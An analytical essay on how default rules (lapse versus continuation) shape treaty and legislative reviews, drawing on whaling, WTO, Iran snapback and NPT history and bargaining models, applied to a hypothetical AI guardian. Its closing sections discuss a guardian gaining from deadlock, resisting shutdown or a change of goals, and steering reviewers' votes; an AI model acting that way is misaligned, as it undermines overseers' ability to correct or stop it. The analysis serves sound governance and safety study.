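Governments could keep whaling despite the ban because the whaling convention lets them opt out of new rules or leave. A government that objects to a new rule within the set period is not bound by it. Norway objected to the ban and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland left in 1992 and came back ten years later with a reservation. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, hunted for decades under a clause that permits whaling for research, then left the commission in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. The governments opposed to whaling prevailed in the commission, but the most determined whaling countries kept hunting, so the ban mainly bound countries that had little objection to it. If an AI guardian prevented governments from opting out or leaving, a little over a quarter of the voting members could block any change to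 a rule and hold everyone else to it for as long as they liked.

Some of the facts had changed in the meantime. According to the commission's own website, as cited by Morishita, humpback whales were increasing by about 10 per cent a year in several areas, and several hundred thousand minke whales lived in the Antarctic. Other populations, such as Antarctic blue whales, remained very small. A review that could act on such evidence might have treated these species differently from one another.

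Members tried other defaults elsewhere in the same Schedule. In 1979 they created a whale sanctuary in the Indian Ocean for ten years. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule* (1989) extended it until 24 October 1992 "unless the Commission decides otherwise", so it would lapse by default. The commission later replaced the end date with a promise to review the sanctuary in 2002. A footnote in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) records that members then agreed to continue the prohibition but did not discuss when to review it again, which left the sanctuary with neither an expiry date nor a review date.

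The Southern Ocean Sanctuary, which dates from 1994, is due for review every ten years. The commission completed the first review in 2004 and the second in 2016, two years late. Outside experts who took part in the first review concluded, in findings that Morishita reprints, that the commission's sanctuaries were "not ecologically justified" and recommended measurable goals. The prohibition continued because ending it required three-quarters of the votes, even after a critical review.

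### When everyone wanted some extension and none passed

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for 166 members, adopted a limit with the opposite default. In 1998 its members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. They usually renewed this moratorium at the ministerial conferences held about every two years (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). Any one member could prevent a renewal.

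The moratorium had already lapsed twice, when the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over disagreements unrelated to downloads. Ministers revived it retrospectively in 2001, and the WTO's General Council, where ambassadors meet between conferences, renewed it in 2004. No member appears to have used the gaps to impose a duty.

Renewal became harder as the limit cost governments more revenue. In 1998 few goods moved electronically, so governments gave up little by promising not to tax them. By 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka were threatening to block the extension. Members had also never agreed on what the promise covered. Indonesia read it as covering the transmission itself but not the value of the film or program it carried. Jose adds that the moratorium was a political commitment that no member could enforce through the WTO's dispute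 procedure.

The terms of renewal also became stricter. In December 2019 the General Council renewed the moratorium until the next conference, which the pandemic delayed until June 2022, so a renewal meant to last a few months lasted two and a half years. The 2022 decision therefore added a calendar date. Digital Watch's *Renewal or beginning of the end of WTO’s e-commerce moratorium?* explains that if the following conference slipped past 31 March 2024, the moratorium would expire unless ministers or the General Council extended it. In 2024 ministers dropped the wording about an extension. The draft decision, the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), kept the moratorium until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and added that it "will expire on that date".

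That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. India, the best-known opponent of renewal, softened its position, and a source close to the talks told the news agency AFP on 28 March that all members now supported renewing, according to The Straits Times' *WTO talks eye fresh extension of e-commerce duties moratorium*. Members still disagreed about the length. The United States wanted a permanent moratorium and Brazil wanted two years, as before. Mediators drafted a compromise of four years plus a buffer year. Brazil offered four years with a review halfway through, but other governments did not support that, Reuters reported in Malay Mail (2026).

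The conference closed in the early hours of 30 March without a decision, and the moratorium expired. The Office of the US Trade Representative blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that the other 164 members had accepted (*Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). A Brazilian diplomat told Reuters that the Americans had "wanted the sky", and that nobody could predict what e-commerce would look like in four or five years. That uncertainty is a good reason for short intervals between reviews, but businesses had reason to prefer long ones because they wanted to know what taxes they would face.

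Other grievances may have played a part. Brazil's ambassador apparently complained that drafts on reforming the WTO had left out agricultural trade and industrial policy, according to Third World Network. Jose describes the renewal as recurring leverage in wider negotiations, because at every conference each member could ask for something in return for its consent.

Many of the people with authority to settle the matter had gone home. Cameroon wrote in a September paper that most ministers leave after about two days, before decisions are made, and that this had happened at each of the last four conferences. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) reproduces the paper and says that members regularly try and fail to do better.

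A second moratorium expired with the first. It had stopped governments from bringing certain complaints under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and developing countries relied on it to protect their health policies. Without it, another government could challenge even lawful measures, such as licensing a local company to make a patented medicine, according to Financial Express' *E commerce moratorium to come up at WTO’s Geneva meeting*. So the lapse hurt poor importers of medicine as well as rich exporters of software.

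The talks moved to Geneva. In May Turkey stopped opposing a temporary extension, but Brazil still opposed it, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). The General Council meeting of 5 and 6 October also ended without a decision, and the moratorium remained lapsed, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026).

Smaller groups of WTO members had meanwhile agreed not to charge one another customs duties on electronic transmissions. During the Yaoundé conference, 67 members announced interim arrangements for an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that includes this commitment. A group of 23 members that included the United States made a separate pledge, which took effect on 8 May. Adding the 67-member agreement to the WTO's rules also requires consensus, which opponents have withheld. In July the United States joined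 India, Pakistan and Brazil in questioning the agreement's status (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)). In October the American delegation criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps its signed documents, while the European Union defended her (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026)).

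The lapse had no clear winner. Brazil regained the freedom to charge duties, though it had asked only for a shorter promise. According to Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026), a paper for the UN's trade and development agency estimated that the moratorium could have cost developing countries $10 billion in tariffs in 2017, while an OECD study found that ordinary sales taxes could replace most of the loss. Jose doubts that many governments will impose duties soon, because collecting them is difficult. The United States lost a worldwide commitment but already had promises from dozens of countries. Neither side had much to fear from a lapse, which probably explains why neither gave way. A lapse in a ban on self-copying machines would be more dangerous, because a single country that used the gap could do lasting harm.

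### Sanctions that returned because a vote failed

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231, which ended the Council's earlier sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, restoring them in the usual way would require a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators avoided this by having the Council vote instead on whether to keep the sanctions lifted.

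Under the mechanism, known as snapback, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by notifying the Council and then vetoing the resolution, even if the other 14 members wanted them to stay lifted.

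Resolution 2231's remaining provisions, including snapback itself, would also lapse on 18 October 2025 unless the old sanctions had returned by then. Sanctions relief would therefore become permanent if nobody complained in time, and would end if somebody complained and the Council could not agree.

The United States was the first to try snapback, in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018 but claimed that it could still use snapback because the resolution listed it among the participants. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and successive Council presidents declined to put the matter to a vote. Washington declared the sanctions restored that September, but nearly every other government ignored the declaration.

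Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, and had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to delay the deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The two sides could not agree, and the Council voted twice.

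| Vote in 2025 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September: keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September: a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour both times. The sanctions returned at the start of 28 September, Greenwich time.

The first resolution failed without a veto because it was five votes short of the nine that any resolution requires. If the three governments had instead needed a new resolution to restore sanctions, and no member had changed its position, the nine members that opposed relief would have given it just enough votes to pass. But Russia or China would have vetoed it, and sanctions would not have returned.

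Iran, Russia and China denied that the sanctions had returned. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal by failing to deliver its economic benefits after the Americans left, and had skipped its steps for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had invoked those steps in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were plain. The wording favours the Europeans, since the complaining state need only believe that there has been a breach. But the objection has some force, because lawyers have long held that a party should not benefit from a right under an agreement it has broken. No court had the power to settle the matter.

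The UN Secretariat put people and organisations back on its sanctions list. Russia refused to recognise the change, and on 18 October it joined China and Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. The Europeans had gained a legal basis for worldwide sanctions, but governments that rejected it could go on trading with Iran. The returning resolutions did not restore the inspections. They ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, which it had refused to do before 2015 and refused again. Snapback kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it did not settle who would judge whether a complaint was valid. A guardian enforcing the sanctions could not have treated them as both restored and expired, so its makers would have had to name a judge in advance.

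### Twenty-five years, then a single decision

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five states to have nuclear weapons. During negotiations in the 1960s, Italy, West Germany and some other states that would have to give up the option objected to doing so forever. The treaty therefore required a conference 25 years after it took effect to decide whether it would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The decision needed a majority of all the parties, so an absent government in effect counted as a no, as a blank ballot did in Michigan's 1958 vote on calling a constitutional convention.

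The drafters had not provided for a conference that reached no decision. One reading was that the treaty would end, because it needed a decision to continue. Lawyers pointed out, however, that every option in the clause was an extension of some kind. George Bunn, an American who had helped negotiate the treaty, studied the drafting history and found no intention to let the conference end it. On this second reading, the treaty would stay in force while the parties adjourned and tried again. This seems to have been the more common view, and it is the better one, but a government that wanted to be free of its obligations could have adopted the first reading.

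The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect on 5 March 1970. Its initial 25-year term ended on 5 March 1995, but the conference on extending it did not reach a decision until 11 May. For those 67 days governments behaved as though the treaty were still in force, which fits the view that it did not expire automatically. But they expected a decision soon, so this does not show how they would have acted in a deadlock lasting years.

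The treaty had 178 parties, so a majority was 90. The United States and its allies, Russia and many others wanted an indefinite extension, and a Canadian draft proposing one gathered more than a hundred sponsors. Indonesia and ten other states proposed successive 25-year periods, with a conference at the end of each. The next period would begin automatically unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise. Under this system of scheduled review with continuation as the default, the first conference would have fallen due in 2020, when the pandemic forced the parties to postpone an ordinary meeting on the treaty by two years. If the treaty had been due to lapse that year, it would have needed an emergency renewal.

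Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, wanted to avoid a vote that would put the losers on record against the treaty. He had the conference declare that a majority supported indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely, and nobody forced a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a set of disarmament principles, a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

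The nuclear powers had the most to gain when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, because the other governments gave up the one date on which the treaty needed their consent to continue. The five-yearly review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed outcome, in 2015 because of a dispute over the Middle East, and the treaty continued each time. It is less clear that the bargain was bad for states without nuclear weapons, since they also benefit when their neighbours do not build them. If their leverage had depended on a credible threat to let the treaty end, many of them would have been putting their own security at risk.

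### What kept Intelsat going

In an essay published by Forethought, MacAskill cites the satellite network Intelsat as a precedent. Intelsat began negotiating permanent arrangements after five years, and these came into force four years later. He writes that making the first agreements provisional helped bring in other countries, but he does not discuss what kept the network running during the four years of negotiation.

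The interim agreement of August 1964 stayed in effect until its replacement came into force. It required a committee to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and governments hoped to have them in operation by 1 January 1970. The conference opened in Washington in February 1969, but the members did not finish the text until 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, more than three years after the target date. If the interim agreement had ended on that date, the network that had relayed the moon landing the previous July would have lost the legal basis for its ownership and management.

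Intelsat had a scheduled renegotiation, and its existing rules stayed in force if governments could not agree on new ones, much like the review Jefferson asked for in 1816. Under MacAskill's proposal, the rules would expire without agreement, and Intelsat's history doesn't show how that would work.

The delay suited the United States. Comsat, the company that represented it, managed the system and began with 61 per cent of the shares, which also determined votes. Members who joined later could take up to 17 per cent between them, and the original members' shares shrank in proportion, so Comsat's could not fall below 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 per cent. On important questions it needed some support from others, but nothing could pass without it. Under the permanent agreement, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and Comsat had to stop managing the system after a transition.

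Americans accepted this because they wanted a single worldwide system, and European governments that felt shut out might have built their own. The fixed date for talks gave those governments a chance to press their case, but the agreement set no penalty if the talks failed to reach a conclusion. A country content with half the votes could have kept the interim arrangements in place indefinitely by refusing every replacement.

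## How does the default change what reviewers will agree to?

The United States could refuse one draft after another in the Intelsat talks because refusal left it with an agreement it liked. Anyone who votes on a proposal likewise compares it with what will happen if it fails. Reviewers bargain with the default in mind, so it affects reviews that end in agreement as well as those that end in deadlock.

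### A take-it-or-leave-it vote

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied how voters choose between a proposal and the default in local votes on public spending. In many American states, a school district proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, the district gets a fallback amount that the law sets, which might be nothing or last year's budget.

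Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the proposer wants the largest possible budget, knows what every voter prefers, and makes a single offer that nobody can amend. Each voter has a favourite budget, likes other budgets less the further they are above or below it, and votes yes if the offer is at least as good as the fallback. Everyone votes, and the same taxes pay for the offer and the fallback. If the fallback is smaller than the middle voter's favourite budget, cutting the fallback further can raise the budget that passes but never lower it. For example, voters who would otherwise have to close their schools will accept a budget they think is extravagant.

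A guardian's limits can be treated in the same way. Suppose reviewers set a limit between 0 (no limit) and 10 (a total ban) by simple majority, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their favourite point. The middle member then decides the vote. If she prefers the stricter of two options, so does everyone whose favourite is stricter than hers, and together they form a majority. The same holds if she prefers the looser option.

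Suppose the deciding member wants a limit of 6, the proposer wants 9, and the inherited limit is 8. Under a lapse default, rejecting the offer would bring the limit down to 0, six points from what the deciding member wants. An offer of 9 is only three points away, so she accepts it. Under a continuation default, rejection would leave the limit at 8, two points away, so she accepts only offers between 4 and 8. The proposer can't get more than 8 and leaves the limit alone, so the lapse default produces the stricter rule.

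Now suppose the proposer's favourite is 3. Under the lapse default, an offer of 3 passes because it is closer than 0 to the deciding member's favourite. Under the continuation default, the deciding member will accept nothing looser than 4, so the proposer offers 4.

| Proposer's favourite | Result if the limit would lapse to 0 | Result if the limit would continue at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
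| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 |

If a rule lapses when reviewers reach no decision, the proposer gets exactly what he wants, whatever his position. If the rule continues instead, the result stays between 4 and 8, and the deciding member never does worse than under lapse. A proposer at 0 can get what he wants under lapse by proposing nothing, much as New York's Senate leaders ended the speed cameras by never calling a vote.

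Lapse does not always favour a strict proposer, though. If the deciding member's favourite is 2, she would rather have no limit than one of 8. Under lapse she will accept nothing above 4, but under continuation a proposer whose favourite is 9 can keep the inherited limit of 8. With the same proposer and inherited limit, lapse produces the stricter rule if the deciding member's favourite lies between 4 and 8, and the looser rule if it lies below 4.

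In 1976 Congress was considering a sunset bill that would re-examine every federal programme at least once every five years, starting from a budget of zero. Romer and Rosenthal suggested, going beyond their formal model, that the bill could strengthen the agencies it was meant to control. If most legislators were unwilling to let an agency's budget fall to zero and were too busy to write an alternative, they might approve whatever the agency asked for. For important programmes, a fallback above zero would restrain spending better.

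The proposer's power depends on the ban on amendments. If any member could offer an alternative, someone would propose 6, which beats every other point on the scale in a majority vote, and the default would make no difference. Romer and Rosenthal found that voting may not settle on a choice when the default is a different kind of thing from the options, such as an old bridge compared with designs for a new one. Majorities may prefer design A to design B, design B to the old bridge, and the old bridge to design A, so each choice would lose to another.

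### Seven votes out of nine

Allowing amendments does not remove the default's influence when a decision needs more than a simple majority. Suppose nine members prefer limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, where a higher number is tighter, and changing an inherited limit takes seven votes. If the inherited limit is 3, only six members want it tighter (those at 4 to 9) and only two want it looser, so it stays. A limit below 3 can rise and one above 7 can fall, but no limit from 3 to 7 can change, including those between whole numbers. Political scientists call this range a gridlock interval.

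| Votes needed out of nine | Inherited limits that nobody can change |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 only |
| 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 |
| 8 | 2 to 8 |
| 9 | 1 to 9 |

If the nine reviewers inherit a limit of 7, six of them want a looser one but cannot change it. If they inherit a limit of 3, the six who prefer a higher one can't change it either. Under a continuation default, the founders' choice can therefore survive anywhere across nearly half of the scale, even if no reviewer would choose it as a compromise when starting over.

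Under a lapse default, the inherited limit has no effect, and the member at 3 decides how strict the new one can be. A strict proposal needs her vote, because only six members are stricter than she is. If it is rejected, the limit falls to 0, so she will accept anything up to 6, which is as far above her favourite as 0 is below it. A proposer at 9 therefore gets 6, where a simple majority would have given him 9. If the reviewers had inherited a limit of 7, lapse would produce a looser rule than continuation, whoever made the proposal. A chair who controlled the agenda and wanted no limit could let the rule lapse, although all nine members want some limit.

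### Refusing a change that everybody wants

These examples involve one vote. When a rule stays in force until reviewers change it, their decision at one review becomes the default at the next, so they have a reason to vote against what they currently prefer.

In an invented example, a ban on altering viruses can change only if two blocs both agree. A new disease is spreading, and research that the ban forbids could stop it. Both blocs want to lift the ban until the next review, which would be worth 4 points to the stricter bloc. But the stricter bloc thinks there is an even chance that the disease will be gone by then. If it is, restoring the ban would be worth 10 points to the stricter bloc, but the looser bloc would refuse. On average, the stricter bloc would gain 4 points and lose 5 by lifting the ban, so it votes to keep it. If the ban returned automatically at the next review, the stricter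 bloc would vote to lift it.

*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models two players who choose between two policies, left and right, in an endless series of rounds. Changing the current policy takes both votes, and whatever they choose becomes the default for the next round. Their preferences shift between rounds, so both may favour left at one time and right at another, but one player always leans further right than the other.

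Each player then defends one policy, voting for the other policy only when the immediate gain exceeds some cutoff. Which policy a player defends depends on what they want when the two players disagree, since the fallback has no effect when they agree. A player who prefers right on average will still defend left if the other player leans further right. A higher cutoff for one player also raises the other's. If I expect you to refuse changes, I expect the fallback to last longer, so I have more reason to protect the one I like, and you then have more reason to protect yours.

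In one numerical example, where the players value the next period at 95 per cent of the present one, their real preferences conflict about a third of the time, but they vote for different policies more than three-quarters of the time. If their preferences are far enough apart, the probability that they vote alike falls towards zero as they become more patient. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) add that under certain conditions even players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock.

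This distortion disappears under a simple majority if the members' positions relative to one another stay fixed, because the same middle member decides every vote and can reverse any decision she comes to regret. Under higher thresholds there are two deciding members, those at 3 and 7 in the assembly of nine, and each has a reason to be more stubborn than her views about the limit would justify. More limits would probably be stuck than the table suggests, although Dziuda and Loeper prove their results only for a choice between two policies.

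Making a safety limit easy to impose and hard to remove can backfire, as an example from Dziuda and Loeper shows. Three members vote repeatedly between two policies, which I will call "limit" and "no limit". The middle member leans mildly against the limit, and all three value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. Under simple majority, there is no limit 69 per cent of the time. Now suppose that removing the limit takes all three votes, while imposing it still takes two. If the members voted on their immediate preferences, there would be no limit 55 per cent of the time. But the middle member knows that she could not easily remove a limit once it was imposed, so she hardly ever votes for one, and there is no limit 99.96 per cent of the time.

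### When a temporary rule helps

Dziuda and Loeper favour fixing the fallback in advance, so that today's vote cannot change it. A sunset clause does this if it applies automatically to every decision. Players can then vote for what suits the moment, which raises their combined welfare when changes in conditions are temporary and do not recur. If the same conditions keep returning, such as booms and recessions, the best fallback may differ between them. One player may still lose from a sunset clause and so have a reason to oppose it. Like Jefferson, whose 1789 letter they cite, Dziuda and Loeper doubt that any modern democracy lets a single majority decide every question.

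Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Mandatory versus discretionary spending*, were more favourable to rules that continue. In their model, two parties divide a fixed budget in every period between a public good and private benefits for each side. If they disagree, spending on the public good either falls to zero or stays at the level they last agreed, depending on the arrangement. Continuation leads to more public spending, and both parties expect to do better under it when they are patient, power changes hands often and their priorities are fairly close. Because a party in power may soon lose it, it keeps public spending high so that its opponents will later have to start from a fallback it can accept.

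The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Bowen, Chen and Eraslan kept the parties' priorities constant while Dziuda and Loeper let them shift. When conditions are stable, a continuing rule protects each side while the other is in power, but when conditions change, the same protection leads both sides to keep rules that no longer suit them.

Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, looked for arrangements that avoid both problems. They gave two parties two rounds of bargaining over a public good, with a randomly chosen proposer in each round. Both parties knew in advance how both sides' preferences would change. If the fallback is zero, spending depends on who proposes. If the first-round level carries over as the fallback, spending stays there in the second round when that level lies between the two parties' preferred levels,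 and otherwise depends on the proposer. The parties may agree in the first round on a level that both would immediately like to change in the same direction, because each is thinking about its position in the second.

Their solution is to let the parties choose the present level and the future fallback separately. Suppose two blocs reviewing a limit expect a danger to shrink, and both want a limit of about 8 now and about 4 after the next review. They could agree on a standing limit of 4 and a temporary addition of 4 that ends automatically. In the budget model, no other plan could make one party better off than such a combination does without hurting the other. Over more than two rounds, the parties need clauses with suitable expiry dates, because one standing rule cannot provide a different fallback for each future round.

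If nobody can predict how conditions will change, Bowen and colleagues recommend a rule that varies with the conditions. Their example is ancient Egypt, where the tax rate depended on the height of the Nile flood. In Canada, how many weeks people can claim unemployment benefit depends on the local unemployment rate. A guardian's ban on self-copying machines could similarly relax once a defence had stopped the machines in a set number of trials. Reviewers would then argue less about the fallback and more about who ran the trials.

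### Students dividing a hundred points

Duffy and Kim (2023), in *Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules*, tested the model of Bowen, Chen and Eraslan on 150 students at the University of California, Irvine. In each round, one member of a pair proposed how to divide 100 points between a shared account and two private ones, and the other accepted or refused. One member valued the shared account more than the other did. After each round, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending, and if it continued, the proposer had a 60 per cent chance of keeping the role. After a refusal, some pairs earned nothing in that round, while for others the shared account stayed at the last agreed amount.

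| Same preferences, different fallback | Resets after a refusal | Continues after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Average points in the shared account | 47 | 57 |
| Average that the model predicted | 33 | 55 |
| Proposals refused | 11% | 23% |

The figures for the shared account come from accepted proposals, and 65 points would have maximised the pair's combined earnings. As the model predicted, the continuing fallback led to more shared spending. It also gave the second player more power to refuse, which players used. Overall earnings were similar, at 96 per cent of the possible total under one rule and 98 per cent under the other.

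In the model, nobody ever refuses an offer, because a proposer who knows what the other player will accept never asks for more. Real players refused about one offer in nine, even when refusing meant losing everything in that round. Proposers also gave away points that they would have kept in the model. Duffy and Kim attribute much of the gap between the model and the results to fairness. If a guardian's limits lapsed whenever reviewers failed to agree, fear of a lapse would probably push most reviewers to agree, but the limits would also occasionally lapse when almost nobody wanted them to. The experiment does not test the stubbornness that Dziuda and Loeper describe, because the players' preferences never changed during a game.

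### Who fears the deadline less?

Reviewers can usually haggle and trade favours, so most real negotiations involve more than one offer. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the outcome of such bargaining. When two sides can freely transfer benefits and measure them in the same units, Nash's solution gives each side what it would get from deadlock, plus half of the gain from agreeing.

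Suppose an agreement is worth 100 points. If deadlock is worth nothing to either side, they get 50 each. If side A would lose 40 points from deadlock and side B would lose 10, the gain from agreeing is 150, and splitting that gain equally leaves A with 35 and B with 65. B gets 15 of A's points only because it would lose less from deadlock. If each side would lose 40, the shares would go back to 50 each, and both would have a stronger motive to settle.

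This accounts for much of the leverage that expiring laws give people. Whoever can tolerate a lapse can demand an unrelated concession worth up to what the other side would lose from it. Texas's winding-up year reduced what Dan Patrick could demand for continuing the medical board, because his opponents had less to lose in the short run. Each side therefore has a reason to claim that it doesn't mind a lapse. If both are bluffing and neither believes the other, they can miss a deadline that both wanted to meet.

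### A fallback that nobody wants

A drafter might choose an unpleasant fallback to force a decision. The law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner called such a rule a penalty default in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). A penalty default gives at least one party something unwelcome, so that they will write their own terms or reveal what they know, whereas most legal defaults give people what they would probably have agreed to.

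In one of their examples, from American sales law, a court may supply a reasonable price if the contract leaves it out, but will generally refuse to enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. Buyers and sellers can settle the quantity far more easily than a judge can guess it afterwards. Ayres and Gertner gave a similar account of the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The court denied the owners their lost profits because the carrier had no way to foresee them. That gives a mill owner who wants more protection a reason to tell the carrier what a delay would cost.

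A penalty default works when the people able to prevent the penalty know about it, dislike it and can prevent it without giving up much. Congress met only some of these conditions in August 2011, when it gave a committee of 12 members until November to agree on savings of at least $1.2 trillion over ten years. If they failed, automatic cuts would fall equally on defence, which Republicans tended to protect, and on other programmes, many of which mattered more to Democrats. The committee gave up. The cuts were not due until January 2013, the people they would hurt most were not on the committee, and Congress could always change the law. It postponed the cuts until March 2013, let them begin, and later softened them several times.

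The penalty can also fail to bring agreement sooner. If one side minds it less, it can simply shift the terms in that side's favor. A side can also prefer the penalty to the terms on offer. In 2025, for example, Iran let snapback restore UN sanctions rather than accept the European conditions for a delay.

Letting a ban on a dangerous technology lapse would be a poor penalty default, because the harm would fall mostly on people who had no vote, and the reviewers could not undo it later. A better penalty would fall only on the reviewers.

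### Reviewers of a guardian

Limits rarely vary along a single scale. A ban on self-copying machines, for example, has a size threshold, exemptions for medicine and rules for inspectors, and reviewers who agree about one may disagree about another. When reviewers decide several such questions at once, there is usually no middle member whose preferred option would win a vote against every alternative, and whoever controls the order of the votes has more power than in the single-scale model.

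The guardian might draft the proposals, since it would know the most about how its limits worked. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind a school superintendent who wants a large budget because he sincerely believes in schools. A guardian that sincerely believed in its limits could likewise use reviewers' fear of letting them lapse to win approval for its drafts, so the reviewers would need the right to amend those drafts and enough staff to write their own.

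Long intervals between reviews would make reviewers less patient than the players in these models. A government that discounts the future by 3 per cent a year values a result 25 years away at a little under half of what the same result would be worth today, compared with 95 per cent in the example from Dziuda and Loeper. That should make it more willing to accept a change it likes now. A government that expected to lose office within five years might hardly care about the next fallback.

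The models also assume that voters know what the fallback would be like. After a century of enforcement, nobody would know what happens when a ban on self-copying machines ends. Suppose the deciding member, whose favourite is 6, thinks a lapse is equally likely to be as mild as 0 on her scale, a loss of 6 points, or as bad as a loss of 100. Her expected loss from a lapse is 53 points, so she would accept any limit on the scale, including a total ban.

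Dziuda and Loeper explicitly assume that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's preferences, so each period starts with the same possibilities as the last. A lapsed tax can be restored the next year, but if somebody releases self-copying machines during a lapse, the next review cannot undo the release. Reviewers who understood this would treat a lapse as far worse than any point on the scale, and a continuing ban as something they could still correct later if they could get the votes.

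A government that had secretly designed the banned machines, or believed it had a working defence against them, would also fear a lapse less than its neighbours. If the ban lapsed whenever reviewers failed to agree, Nash's bargaining solution would give that government better terms in every negotiation over renewal. Every government would therefore have a reason to prepare in secret for the end of the ban.

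## Could an AI guardian be relied on to honour the result of a review?

Like the governments at a review, the guardian may have a stake in the default. Its own goals might be better served if the reviewers voted one way, or if they never reached a decision. New York's speed cameras stopped issuing tickets in 2018 because city officials obeyed a deadline. A guardian would run its own equipment, so a deadline could bind it only if it was built to comply or if somebody else could make it stop.

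### What the guardian would have to do

The guardian would have to recognise that the deadline had arrived. If the clause names a date, the guardian needs a clock that nobody can falsify, because a false date could end a limit early. If the clause sets the deadline by an amount of computation, the guardian's own workload affects when the review falls. The clause must also cover a review that nobody holds, as in Oklahoma, or one that a pandemic delays, as at the WTO.

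To honour the result of a review, the guardian would have to accept someone else's finding that a motion had passed or that the reviewers had deadlocked. People can dispute such findings for years, and governments still disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025. A guardian that settled these disputes itself would be judging its own case. Its makers could program it to obey any finding signed by an outside court, but then anyone who stole the court's signing keys could command the guardian. If it were allowed to reject findings it judged to be forged, it might also reject genuine ones. Requiring signatures from officials in many countries would make theft harder but would not resolve this dilemma.

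*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats questions of this kind as the main difficulty in stopping any AI system. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It could cut off access, but the two sides disagreed about who should have the power to stop the models, on what evidence, and whose judgement of their safety should count. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the security bypass that had prompted the order.

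The guardian would also have to stay out of the campaign before the vote, and then stop, hand over or carry on as the result required. Stopping is hard to define. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an AI that receives a shutdown signal while it is putting up a building. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first dismantles what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. Similarly, a guardian that had confiscated stocks of engineered viruses could not safely switch off the freezers. Perez compares such cases to chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the leak that the operators want to prevent.

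Rules for restarting are even scarcer. Perez surveyed 40 laws, frameworks and other instruments on AI and found that seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation might resume. If a guardian's mandate lapsed in a deadlock and the reviewers renewed it a month later, somebody would need to know which of its old orders still applied.

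### Why a guardian might gain from deadlock

Suppose the guardian chooses whatever actions it expects will best keep anyone from building self-copying machines, and it predicts that people will build more of them if the ban lapses. It then has a reason to take any easy action that makes a lapse less likely, even if it has no fear of death or love of power.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-directed systems will tend to keep themselves running and preserve their goals, because doing so helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Goertzel replied that this reasoning was mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing with others of similar strength, whereas his AI Nanny would have no equal. That may answer the worry that competition would make the AI greedy, but reviewers could threaten its goal by voting, without being its equals. A nanny that never changed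 its goals, as Goertzel intended, would keep pursuing a ban after the reviewers had decided to drop it.

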